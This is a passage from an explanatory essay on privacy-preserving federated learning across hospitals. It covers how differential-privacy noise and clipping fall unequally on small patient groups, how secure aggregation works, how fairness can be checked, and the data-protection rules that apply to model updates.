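|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 49 | 20 | 0 |
| Clipping limit of 1 | 49 | 2 | 1 |
| Clipping limit of 10 | 49 | 20 | 10 |

With a limit of 1, the common signal is 49 times the noise, but the rare signal is only twice the noise. A limit of 10 leaves every gradient intact, but the noise grows with the limit, so the rare signal is still only twice the noise and the common signal is now weaker relative to the noise.

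In general, $m$ rare patients add at most $m$ times the limit to the sum, and the noise is $\sigma$ times the limit. In any one step, therefore,

$$\frac{\text{rare signal}}{\text{noise}} \;\le\; \frac{m}{\sigma},$$

whatever limit the hospital chooses. It can raise this ratio with larger batches or less noise, which use more of the privacy budget, or by finding more patients with the disease.

In the example, a clipping limit of 1 turns the training step almost entirely towards the common patients, reducing its angle from the common direction from 22 degrees to 2. This happens at every step, so the error builds up. But the noise is different each time and tends to cancel out over a long run.

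The part of the noise that doesn't cancel depends on how sharply a group's error curves. If a step adds noise with standard deviation $s$ to every parameter, it raises the expected error of group $a$ by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\operatorname{Tr}(H_a),$$

where $H_a$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the group's error and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up its diagonal. For hospitals D and E, whose errors were $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $\tfrac92(w-1)^2$, the second derivatives are 1 and 9. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.02 to D's error and 0.18 to E's, although both use the same noisy model.

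### The first evidence of unequal losses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested clipping and noise, separately and together, on handwritten digits. They kept 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without either, the model recognised 97% of the 8s. Clipping alone lowered this to 93%, and so did noise alone. Together they lowered it to 77%, at an ε of 6.2. This is a loss of 20 points, while the separate losses add up to 8. Accuracy on the digit 2, which had its full set of examples, fell from 99% to 98%.

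The worked example suggests why clipping and noise are so harmful together. The rare digit's gradients are long enough to stand out from the noise if they aren't clipped, and even clipped gradients can still change the parameters that only the rare digit uses if no noise is added.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. A model that classified faces by sex lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A model that judged the mood of tweets lost more on tweets in African-American English. But group size didn't fully explain the losses. In a test on wildlife photographs, the private model still did well on reptiles, although relatively few were in the training data.

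In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) compared two effects of clipping, which can shorten a training step and change its direction. They also used digits with few 8s, but added no noise. The model recognised 93.5% of the 8s when clipping changed only the length of each step, and 84.1% when it changed only the direction. For the digit 2, the figures were 99.0% and 96.8%. A higher learning rate can make up for steps that are too short, but not for steps in the wrong direction.

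Esipova and colleagues therefore recommend shrinking all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, instead of clipping only the long ones. In the example with 100 patients, this would divide every gradient by ten. The step would then point in the right direction, but the common signal would be only 4.9 times the noise, just as with a limit of 10. They found that their method reduced both the overall loss and the gaps between groups. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) retested the method with many combinations of training settings and concluded that it may work only with some of them.

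### Hospital records and the influence of minority patients

The first detailed test on clinical data, *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), was much more discouraging. It used 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV, and 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH. The table shows AUROCs for logistic regressions on the intensive-care data and for a neural network on the X-rays.

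| Task | No noise | Very loose budget | Strict budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.76 (ε = 350,000) | 0.60 (ε = 3.5) |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.66 (ε = 350,000) | 0.60 (ε = 3.5) |
| Start of drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.87 (ε = 16 million) | 0.77 (ε = 0.9) |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.51 (ε = 174,000) | 0.49 (ε = 0.8) |

Deaths were much rarer than long stays, and predictions of death lost more than twice as much accuracy as predictions of long stays at the same privacy budget. This fits the idea that DP-SGD does the most harm when few patients have the outcome.

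Privacy noise hardly changed the gaps between Black and white patients, or between men and women on the X-rays. This isn't reassuring on its own, because a model that predicted at random would be equally bad for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore also estimated each training patient's influence, which is how much that patient's record helps or harms the prediction for somebody else. Between training without noise and training with a strict privacy budget, the most helpful group for predicting deaths changed from patients who died to survivors. For Black patients, the most helpful group changed from other Black patients to white patients.

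The evidence for this second change is weaker than it sounds. With the strict budget, Black patients' records still had a slightly helpful average influence on predictions for Black patients (0.12), while white patients' records had a harmful one (−0.40), but the spread was several times larger than either average. These figures also come from a model with an AUROC of 0.60, so they describe influence on predictions that were already poor.

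The AUROC on X-rays fell almost to 0.5 at an ε of 174,000, probably because the training settings were unsuitable for DP-SGD. Privacy itself does not explain the drop, since an ε that large requires very little noise, and Ziller and colleagues lost hardly any accuracy on medical images at budgets that loose.

### Chest X-ray models with small gaps

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who trained on 153,502 chest X-rays after pretraining on public ones, found much smaller effects. Their AUROCs by age were:

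| Age | Training images | No noise | ε = 7.9 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The youngest group was by far the smallest, but it lost the least. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young people have X-rays that are easier to read because they have fewer other illnesses and can cooperate better during imaging. Women, who supplied about a third of the images, lost about as much as men at an ε of 7.9 and slightly less at 0.29.

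Private training still widened the gap between the youngest and oldest groups, from about 0.035 without noise to 0.042 at an ε of 7.9 and 0.052 at 0.29. The researchers conclude that private training largely doesn't amplify discrimination, which is reasonable for the looser privacy budget but less so for the strictest one.

Across the eight diagnoses, the loss had almost no relation to the number of cases (a correlation of 0.06). Diagnoses that the model already found difficult tended to lose more, but the correlation was only 0.44, which could easily be chance with so few diagnoses.

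The result was less favourable for their much smaller collection of CT scans, where the model had 975 training scans and no pretraining. At an ε of 0.29, its accuracy was 9.0 percentage points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for the rest, and 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest quarter. At an ε of 8, no age group differed from the rest by more than 2.6 points. Each quarter had only about 80 test patients, so a nine-point difference is roughly seven people.

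Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind also got good results in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million everyday photographs, then retrained all of it on chest X-rays with DP-SGD.

| Dataset | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

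The researchers repeated the training 20 times and compared patients by age, sex, race and insurance on MIMIC-CXR, and by age and sex on CheXpert. At an ε of 8, gaps between groups were not systematically larger than without noise. The private and ordinary models differed more in small groups, but in both directions. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the largest gap was wider at a stricter ε of 0.5 than at 8. As in the study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, the privacy budget covers single X-rays.

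### Why the studies disagree

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Suriyakumar and colleagues' X-ray network and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face network were also pretrained on everyday photographs. Berrada and colleagues attribute their accuracy mainly to a network that works well without batch normalisation and, to a lesser extent, to very large batches (4,096 X-rays), a carefully chosen noise multiplier, and averaging the parameters over the course of training.

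They also tested whether the unevenness comes from privacy or simply from a less accurate model. On everyday photographs in ten equally common classes, a private model trained from scratch reached 81% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 93% without noise. It did worse on the hardest class, cats. But a model trained without noise and stopped early, at about 80% accuracy, did about as badly on its worst class. Better private training should therefore narrow such gaps as it raises overall accuracy.

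This no longer worked when a class was very rare. With only about 500 cats in the training data, a tenth of the usual number, the private model never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%. Cars are easier to recognise. With a quarter or half of the usual number of cars, the private model did as well on them as an ordinary model of the same overall accuracy, but with a tenth it did clearly worse. The number of examples a group needs therefore depends on how hard it is to recognise.

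This may explain why the model did well on X-rays from small age groups. Pneumonia looks broadly similar at 25 and at 65, so the model can learn to recognise it in a small age group from patients of other ages, but it can't learn to recognise a rare disease from patients who don't have it.

Whether privacy noise appears to widen gaps between groups also depends on the measure used. Demelius and colleagues compared private models, trained at an ε of 5, with ordinary ones on non-medical data. On a dataset for predicting income, privacy widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the AUROC gap. A shift in predicted risks can change accuracy without affecting AUROC, as in Das and colleagues' heart disease results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured accuracy, while the X-ray studies relied mainly on AUROC. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared accuracy, they found that the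 under-30s' advantage over other patients grew from 4.0 percentage points without noise to 7.1 at an ε of 0.29.

Earlier work had suggested that the unequal losses come from reusing settings chosen for training without privacy noise. Demelius and colleagues found that choosing settings on the private model often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but didn't reliably remove the unequal losses.

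For very small groups, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a guarantee of ε for each record implies a guarantee of $k\varepsilon$ for any $k$ records. Suppose a hospital has two patients with some disease and trains with an ε of 1. Ignoring δ, no result can be more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely with their records as without them. No training method that meets this guarantee can reliably learn to recognise the disease from these two patients if it would almost never recognise it without them. For 500 patients, the factor is too large to rule anything out. The failures on 500 cats and 500 handwritten 8s therefore don't follow from this limit, and better training methods might avoid them.

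### From patient groups to hospitals

Few medical studies have checked for unequal losses in accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and list only five that examined fairness under differential privacy. All five compared patients by age or sex, one also by race, and none compared hospitals. Tayebi Arasteh, who co-wrote the review, is first author of three of the five, so the evidence comes from few independent groups. Mohammadi and colleagues report that several studies found wider gaps with differential privacy. Rahman and colleagues, whose study is not among the five, audited their HIV model city by city.

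The closest early experiment studied individual people instead of hospitals. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov simulated federated training of a next-word prediction model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with noise meant to hide each user's whole contribution. Overall accuracy was about 18% with or without privacy, but the private model did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for those with very small ones. Users who wrote more varied posts sent larger updates, so clipping removed more from them.

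A hospital with unusual patients could have the same problem. Suppose each patient's gradient has a length of 0.1 at hospital A, which has 10,000 patients, and a length of 1 at hospital C, which has 100. In an average weighted by hospital size, C's patients together have a tenth as much influence as A's. If both hospitals clip gradients to a length of 0.1, C's share falls to a hundredth of A's. C could choose a higher clipping limit without weakening its privacy guarantee, but the noise it adds would grow in proportion.

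Joining a federation can still help patients with rare diseases. Suppose ten equally large hospitals each have two such patients in a batch. At each hospital alone, the signal from these patients is at most $2/\sigma$ times the noise. Together the hospitals have 20 such patients, but their independent noise grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so the limit rises to about $6.3/\sigma$. With pooled training and noise added only once, the limit would be $20/\sigma$.

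### When hospitals choose different budgets

Hospitals that choose their own privacy budgets, as Liu and colleagues recommend, send updates with different amounts of noise. If the server gives every hospital its usual weight, the more cautious hospitals make the model noisier for the other hospitals' patients. If it gives noisy updates less weight, the model may fit the more cautious hospitals' patients badly.

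Suppose hospitals F and G have the same number of patients and each estimates one parameter. F uses an ε of 8 and G an ε of 1, so G needs roughly eight times as much noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at F and 0.8 at G. The server minimises the noise in the average by weighting each estimate by one divided by its variance, which gives F 98.5% of the weight and G 1.5%. The table shows the expected squared error at each hospital when the correct value is the same for both and when the correct values differ by 1.

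| | F, same value | G, same value | F, different values | G, different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Equal weights | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Weights based on noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Each uses its own best mix | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Giving G less weight helps its patients when the hospitals are alike, because they get F's much more precise estimate. When the hospitals differ, it leaves those patients worse off than if G had trained alone. G's patients do better with noise-based weights than with equal ones if the right values for the two hospitals are less than about 0.46 apart, and worse if they are further apart. Equal weights are bad for F whether or not the hospitals are alike, so F would have good reason to leave.

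Noise-based weights also give hospitals an incentive to protect their patients less. G could raise its weight from 1.5% to 50% by loosening its ε from 1 to 8. This would give the hospital more influence over the model but expose its patients to more privacy risk.

Small hospitals face a similar problem even when everyone uses the same ε, because their updates are noisier. If A, B and C train together, weights chosen only to minimise that noise would cut C's share from 0.9% to about 0.01%. Some fairness methods instead give more weight to a struggling hospital, but raising C's share to a third would make its noise in the shared model 37 times as large. A hospital that wants to count rare patients several times faces the same difficulty, because counting a record ten times requires ten times the noise for the same privacy guarantee.

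Personalisation avoids much of this conflict. In the last row of the table, each hospital combines the two noisy estimates using weights that suit its own patients. When the right values differ, G gives its own estimate 61% of the weight, and its error is lower than with either shared average or with training alone. For a whole model, the server could use noise-based weights for the shared part, while mean-regularised personalisation lets each hospital choose how closely to follow it. If G does not share its final model, it can also fine-tune the shared model without noise.

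Suriyakumar and colleagues reject the simpler fix of giving rare patients less privacy so that the model can learn more from them. Those patients are often the easiest to identify through membership inference, and some belong to groups that already have reason to distrust medical institutions. They suggest tracking each patient's privacy loss separately instead of assuming the worst case for everyone. A hospital could then adjust the clipping for each patient so that the model learns more from rare cases.

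## What fairness checks need to see, and what encryption and contracts allow

Checking whether a shared model is fair to every hospital usually requires comparing its results across hospitals. Encryption can protect patients by hiding each hospital's update, but it can also hide the information needed for that comparison. Hospitals can still compute many fairness measures together without revealing their individual results.

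### Adding up updates without reading them

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets a server compute the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

For one parameter, hospitals A, B and C had updates of +0.10, −0.20 and +1.00. Multiplying each update by the hospital's number of patients (10,000, 1,000 and 100) gives 1,000, −200 and 100. All the arithmetic wraps round to 0 at 10,000, like a car's odometer.

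| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | + 5,210 + 6,530 | 2,740 |
| B | −200 | − 5,210 + 8,025 | 2,615 |
| C | 100 | − 6,530 − 8,025 | 5,545 |

The messages add up to 10,900, which wraps round to 900, the correct total. Dividing by 11,100 patients gives 0.08, the same average as without masks. Nobody can work out A's number from its message alone, because the masks were equally likely to turn 1,000 into any number from 0 to 9,999. In a real federation, the hospitals mask every parameter, and their computers generate new masks for each round from keys exchanged beforehand.

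The protocol needs a plan for hospitals that drop out. If C's message never arrives, the other two messages add up to 5,355 instead of 800, because C's masks are missing. A and B can repair the total by telling the server which masks they shared with C. But if C's message was only late, the server can then remove the masks from it and read C's update. Practical protocols add another layer of masks to prevent this. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) recommends agreeing in advance whether to continue, wait or restart when a hospital drops out. Restarting is usually practical because hospitals seldom drop out.

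Homomorphic encryption achieves the same result by letting a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each hospital encrypts its update, the server adds up the encrypted updates without being able to read them, and the hospitals decrypt the total. But if every hospital has the same decryption key, a server that conspires with C can read A's update. With pairwise masks, the server and C could learn only the sum of A's and B's updates, because C doesn't know the mask that A and B share.

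In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) tested the method on the records of 660,427 people, divided between four sites by Swedish county. Their neural network, which predicted heart attacks and heart failure, had an AUROC of 0.680 without encryption and 0.686 with it. Training took 17.7 hours with encryption and 10.5 without, but encrypting and decrypting an update took only about 0.02 seconds, so these steps probably explain little of the delay. The network had just 66 parameters, yet its encrypted updates took up 5.4 megabytes. Some of the platform developers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed considered homomorphic encryption too resource-intensive for training.

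### What the sum and the finished model reveal

Neither method hides the sum, so if only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update and recover the other's exactly. If A and B train together, the total is 800, and B can subtract its own −200 to get A's 1,000. Two hospitals can use secure aggregation to hide their updates from an outside server, but not from each other. In a larger federation, all the hospitals but one could combine their updates and recover the remaining hospital's update in the same way.

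A dominant hospital's update is also poorly hidden, even from the server. In the three-hospital example, dividing the total of 900 by A's 10,000 patients gives 0.09, which is close to A's true update. C's update is much better hidden because C contributes so little to the total.

Encryption doesn't change the finished model, so membership inference works equally well against it either way. Sharma and colleagues compared homomorphic encryption with differential privacy and preferred encryption because it didn't reduce accuracy. But only differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about a patient, so hospitals that plan to share their model can't use encryption as a substitute.

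Secure aggregation and added noise work well together. Suppose ten equally large hospitals average their updates after every training step. If each has to protect its own update, the noise in the average is about 32% of the noise one hospital adds. If secure aggregation hides the separate updates, only the total needs full protection, so each hospital can add about a third as much noise. The noise in the average then falls to 10% of what one hospital originally added, the same as in pooled training. However, the hospitals have to trust each other more, because a hospital that secretly leaves out its noise weakens the protection of everyone's patients.

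### What the fairness standards need

Some of the fairness standards depend on information that encryption hides:

- Min-max and q-fair training give more weight to hospitals with high errors, so they depend on each hospital's error in every round.
- Equal gains also depend on how well each hospital could do alone.
- Contribution scores compare models trained with and without each hospital.
- Patient-group checks need errors broken down by age, sex or ethnicity, and a hospital that doesn't record ethnicity can't supply them at all.

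To check that no hospital is worse off than if it had trained alone, each hospital can compare the shared model with a model trained only on its own data, using its own patients and without disclosing anything.

An average error looks harmless, but it can reveal a diagnosis if a hospital reports it twice. Suppose C measures error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It reports 0.500 for 20 test patients and then, with the same model, 0.553 after adding one more. The new patient's own error is

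$$21\times 0.553 - 20\times 0.500 \approx 1.61 .$$

Suppose someone has a patient's record and the model, and can see that the model gave her a 20% risk of having a condition. If they also learn that the model's error for her was 1.61, they can tell that she has the condition, because the error would be 0.22 if she didn't.

Of the fairness checks, contribution scores conflict most directly with secure aggregation. To measure what hospital C adds, the server might request the total with C (900) and without C (800). The difference, 100, is C's update. Shapley values also require a model from each hospital alone, and the sum for a single hospital is that hospital's update.

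Data quality checks are also harder if the server sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates, because it can't tell which hospital sent a bad one. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a paper the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) worked on with the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes several checks. The server can compare statistics about the hospitals' data, test whether each local model improves the shared one, or look for unusual updates that might come from sabotage.

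### Measures that hospitals can compute as sums

Secure aggregation can add up error counts as well as model updates. To check fairness between patient groups, each hospital can mask the number of patients tested and the number misdiagnosed in each group. The totals give the error rate for a group, such as women, across the federation without revealing any individual hospital's figures.

Fair weighting often needs only sums too. In q-fair training, the extra weight $F_k^q$ depends only on hospital $k$'s own error, so the hospital can multiply its gradient by it before masking. With $K$ hospitals, the multiplier that EAGLE uses for equal gains simplifies to

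$$1+\frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\Big(K r_k-\sum_{j} r_j\Big),$$

so the hospital needs only its own gap, $r_k$, and the total.

Hospitals can also use masked totals to find the highest error rate. Under model X, the error rates at A, B and C were 0.09, 0.14 and 0.22. If each hospital raises its error rate to the 20th power before masking, the 20th root of the total is 0.220. This reveals to the server that the highest error rate is about 0.22, but not which hospital has it.

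The hospitals can use the sum of their error rates and the sum of the squares of those rates to calculate how much they differ. But B knows its own rate, so it can work out from the two sums that the others are 0.09 and 0.22, and it can probably guess which belongs to C. With only three hospitals, sums hide little about each one, and the risk grows with each additional measure they publish.

These methods also rely on hospitals to report honestly. A hospital that exaggerates its error gets more weight, and masking makes the exaggeration harder to notice. Contribution scores remain difficult to compute privately. Hospitals could test every combination of updates under encryption and reveal only the final scores, but there are many combinations, and encrypted arithmetic is slow.

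### Reporting errors with noise

Hospitals could instead report their error rates openly, adding noise for differential privacy. Suppose each hospital tests the model on a fifth of its patients and uses an ε of 0.5. One patient changes an error rate by at most $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of test patients, so the formula used for the disease rates also applies here.

| Hospital | Test patients | Noise in one report (percentage points) |
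|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| B | 200 | 4.9 |
| C | 20 | 49 |

The noise makes C's report useless, and a rule to protect the worst-off hospital would most likely apply to C. Min-max training would also need a new report every round, which requires either more noise or a larger privacy budget. Noisy reports can work among large hospitals, but a small hospital gets better protection for the same accuracy by masking its results within a total.

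### FedFair

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FedFair*, describe a way to train a model that is fair to two patient groups without collecting the records. Each hospital $i$ computes the gap between the groups' average errors, counting only patients with a chosen outcome, such as those who have the disease:

$$D_i = L_i^{a} - L_i^{b}.$$

The server then trains the most accurate model it can while keeping the average gap within a set tolerance $t$:

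$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\right| \le t .$$

Averaging the hospitals' estimates is more reliable than using any one hospital's. If the hospitals have similar patients and equally uncertain estimates, the average over $N$ hospitals has $1/N$ of the variance of a single hospital's estimate.

Chu and colleagues tested FedFair on three non-medical datasets. One, used to predict high incomes, was divided at random among 50 participants. A logistic regression trained on it with federated averaging scored 0.83 for both accuracy and fairness, where a fairness score of 1 means no gap between men and women. FedFair raised the fairness score to 0.97 without lowering accuracy. On a dataset about reoffending, fairness rose from 0.79 to 0.95 and accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.67.

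The paper's claim that FedFair reveals nothing about a participant's data is too strong. In every round, each participant sends the server its own gap and two gradients, and gradients can expose records. The algorithm uses only the sums of these values across participants, so adding secure aggregation would fix much of the problem.

Differences between hospitals are harder to handle. Suppose the model's error is 0.2 higher for women at one hospital and 0.2 higher for men at another. The average gap is zero, so FedFair would accept the model, although it is unfair at both. These tests divided the data among participants at random, which made the participants alike, so this problem couldn't show up. A small hospital may also have no patients with the chosen outcome in one of the groups, in which case it can't compute a gap.

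### A trusted auditor

An independent auditor could receive the hospitals' separate results or updates and publish only its conclusions. This is the most practical way to produce contribution scores, and it also lets the auditor look for exaggerated errors and faulty updates. In the one real use of contribution scoring that Kuo and colleagues found, academic researchers estimated the contributions with a system separate from the participants' network.

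The auditor then knows everything that encryption hid from the server, so a break-in or a dishonest employee could expose that information. The hospitals can reduce this risk by giving the auditor error rates instead of updates, but contribution scores require the updates. An auditor with its own patient data for testing needs only the finished model, but those patients may not resemble C's.

### What working networks do

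Most working networks rely on contracts instead of elaborate cryptography. Every project that Kuo and colleagues heard about had legal contracts that covered things like the training protocol, who may use the model, and penalties for breaking the rules. Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator. Some interviewees were working on encryption or differential privacy, while others thought their collaborations didn't need them.

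Kuo and colleagues argue that research on federated learning concentrates on the wrong problems for organisations like hospitals. Researchers study complicated differences between participants' data, whereas many practitioners worry that a partner with less data will gain more. To address this worry, networks usually admit organisations of similar size, ask for roughly equal contributions and give everyone the same model. That avoids arguments about fairness, but it can exclude hospitals like C, which have the most to gain. The practitioners' worry also covers only part of the fairness problem, since hospitals of equal size can still get very different results from one model.

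Contracts work better if software enforces their terms. Zhang and colleagues built a platform called FLA³ for an international group that studies blood counts. Before every round, the server checks four things about each hospital:

- The study's approval is still valid.
- The hospital belongs to the study.
- Its membership hasn't expired.
- Its role allows what it is asking to do. Participants can train and evaluate the model, while observers can only evaluate it.

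If any information is missing, the server refuses the request. A hospital whose ethics approval expires during training therefore drops out at the next round. The server keeps a signed record of each decision, so an inspector can detect whether anyone has changed it later. The rules gave the expected answer in all 47 test cases, 19 of which were attempts to bypass them or exploit errors.

The group has installed the platform at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. When the paper appeared in March 2026, live training across them still needed approvals, and the researchers hadn't yet tested the platform with secure aggregation or differential privacy. Its records can prove who took part and when, but not whether a hospital sent an honest update or whether the model works for its patients.

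Real deployments are still a small share of published work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found them in 5.2% of 612 healthcare studies, while Li, Xu and colleagues counted 10 among the 107 studies they reviewed. The reviews chose their studies differently, so the higher share doesn't show that deployment is growing. Both also counted only published studies, so they may miss hospital networks that operate without publishing. DataTools4Heart, a platform for heart research, is one of the newer projects. Seven hospitals in seven countries were testing it on real clinical data in September 2026, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

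### Whether updates and models are personal data

If an update counts as personal data, a hospital needs a legal basis to send it, just as it would for a patient record. European regulators don't assume that updates are anonymous. The AEPD paper says each organisation responsible for the records should assess its updates and models case by case, though it accepts that reconstructing records is difficult and would work for only a fraction of the training data. In Britain, RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a government post giving a regulator's perspective, similarly warns that updates may indirectly expose identifiable information. It advises organisations that find this risk to combine federated learning with other protections.

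The main guidance on finished models is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of getting personal data about anyone in the training set, from the model's parameters or by querying it. Regulators have to consider every method somebody is reasonably likely to use to get that data, and the opinion mentions membership inference.

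This test applies to every person in the data, so a low average risk is not enough. A model could fail it because of the few patients whom Knolle and colleagues' attack identified almost perfectly. The opinion doesn't set a maximum ε. A hospital can support its case with evidence that the model resists current attacks, but a regulator makes the final decision.

Under the EDPB's later, broader draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A's update might therefore be personal data for a server that can read it, but not for one that receives only a masked version. A partner hospital that has treated some of the same patients might identify them more easily than an outsider would. The guidelines are not final,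 and the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

EU lawmakers are also negotiating changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states announced their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

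The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, has been in force since March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health records for research apply from March 2029. Researchers with a permit will work on the records inside a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. If a model update counts as personal data, it might therefore have to stay in that environment.

In the United States, HIPAA's privacy rule predates federated learning and doesn't mention model updates. It gives hospitals two ways to show that health information no longer identifies anyone. They can remove 18 types of identifier, such as names and record numbers, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method is poorly suited to model updates, which contain no names but may still allow someone to reconstruct a scan. An expert could instead measure the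 risk directly by attacking the updates and the model.

### Who sets the privacy budget and the fairness rule

Neither the EDPB's opinion nor HIPAA sets a privacy budget or specifies how a federation should weight its members, so the hospitals have to agree on both. In the larger networks that Kuo and colleagues describe, an "inner circle" makes most of the decisions. Its members usually have the strongest technical teams or have invested the most. The others join because they expect to benefit. Each hospital's lawyers still have to approve the terms.

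This gives a hospital like C little influence over choices that affect it more than they affect most hospitals. Liu and colleagues propose letting each hospital choose its own ε, which would give C control over its patients' protection but not over how much weight the server gives its updates.

Hospitals may never discuss the fairness rule, but if they keep the usual weights of federated averaging, they have put the average patient ahead of the worst-off hospital. Changing the weights later could mean reopening a contract that every hospital's lawyers have approved. Before training starts, while hospital C can still refuse to sign, the hospitals would do better to agree on the fairness measure, the test patients and who may see each hospital's results.

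## Whether all three aims can be met at once

Before hospitals agree on a privacy budget and a fairness rule, they need to know whether any model can satisfy both and still be accurate. A short argument suggests that none can:

1. Strong privacy requires noise, which does more harm in smaller cohorts.
2. Some hospitals have small cohorts.
3. Fairness to those hospitals requires giving their updates more weight.
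4. The extra weight lets more of their noise into the model that every hospital uses.

If all of this is true, hospitals with a strict privacy budget must accept a model that performs worse either for their smallest partner or for all the others.

### What it costs to give a small hospital more weight

The disease rates at hospitals A, B and C, with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 patients, show how large the effect can be. With an ε of 0.5, hospital $k$ publishes its rate with noise of $9.7/n_k$. If the server averages the rates with weights $w_k$, the noise in the average is

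$$9.7\,\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{w_k}{n_k}\right)^2}.$$

With weights by size, this comes to 0.15 percentage points. With equal weights it is

$$\frac{9.7}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000^2}+\frac{1}{1{,}000^2}+\frac{1}{100^2}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

which is about 21 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from C.

A trusted server that added noise only once couldn't avoid this. If the hospitals are weighted equally, swapping one of C's patients for another can change the average by 1/300, compared with 1/11,100 if they are weighted by size. Hiding a change of 1/300 takes noise of 9.7/300, which is again 3.2 points. Differential privacy limits each record's influence, but equal weighting gives each of C's 100 patients a lot of influence because together they have a third of the total weight.

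Extra weight is useful to C only if its patients differ from those at A and B. Suppose the true rate is 20% at C and 10% at A and B. The table shows the typical error in each hospital's estimate of its own rate, in percentage points, including sampling error.

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Own noisy estimate | 0.32 | 10.5 |
| Shared average, weights by size | 0.34 | 9.9 |
| Shared average, equal weights | 4.9 | 7.5 |
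| Each hospital's own best mix | 0.31 | 7.2 |
| Best mix, with own data free of noise | 0.29 | 3.7 |

Equal weights help C, but they make A's error 14 times as large. Both hospitals do better if each chooses its own weights for the published rates. C then gives about half the weight to its own noisy rate, and A gives almost no weight to C's rate.

In the last row, each hospital keeps its final estimate to itself and uses its own records without noise. C's error is 3.7 points, the same as if no hospital added noise.

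### Where the argument breaks down

When every hospital adds noise to protect its own update, the noise does more harm in small cohorts, but pretraining and the partial cancelling of noise between hospitals can reduce the damage. If updates are weighted by hospital size, a small hospital adds no more noise to the average than a large one, so it causes its partners no extra harm unless its weight is raised.

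Federations can also partly control how small their participants are. Hospitals under one provider, like the Austrian networks in the delirium study, may be able to combine their records and join as a single participant. Admitting only hospitals of similar size, as many networks do, also removes the conflict, but it leaves small hospitals out.

Fairness standards that aim for equal performance, or for the best result for the worst-off hospital, often call for extra weight, but others do not. If hospitals require only that none ends up worse off than it would alone, C does not need more weight in the example, because the size-weighted average is already slightly better for it than its own noisy estimate. A standard that rewards contribution would give C less than the other hospitals.

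Privacy noise also weakens C's own case for extra weight. With the noise, equal weights give C a better estimate than size weights only if C's true rate differs from the others' by more than about 4.6 points, compared with 1.4 points without it.

The weakest step is the assumption that every hospital must use the same model. Personalisation gives C a model that suits its patients without adding C's noise to A's model. But a hospital has to guess how much its patients differ from the others', and C has to keep the noise in its final model if it plans to share or sell it. Mixing models also can't supply more examples of a disease if C has the federation's only two patients with it.

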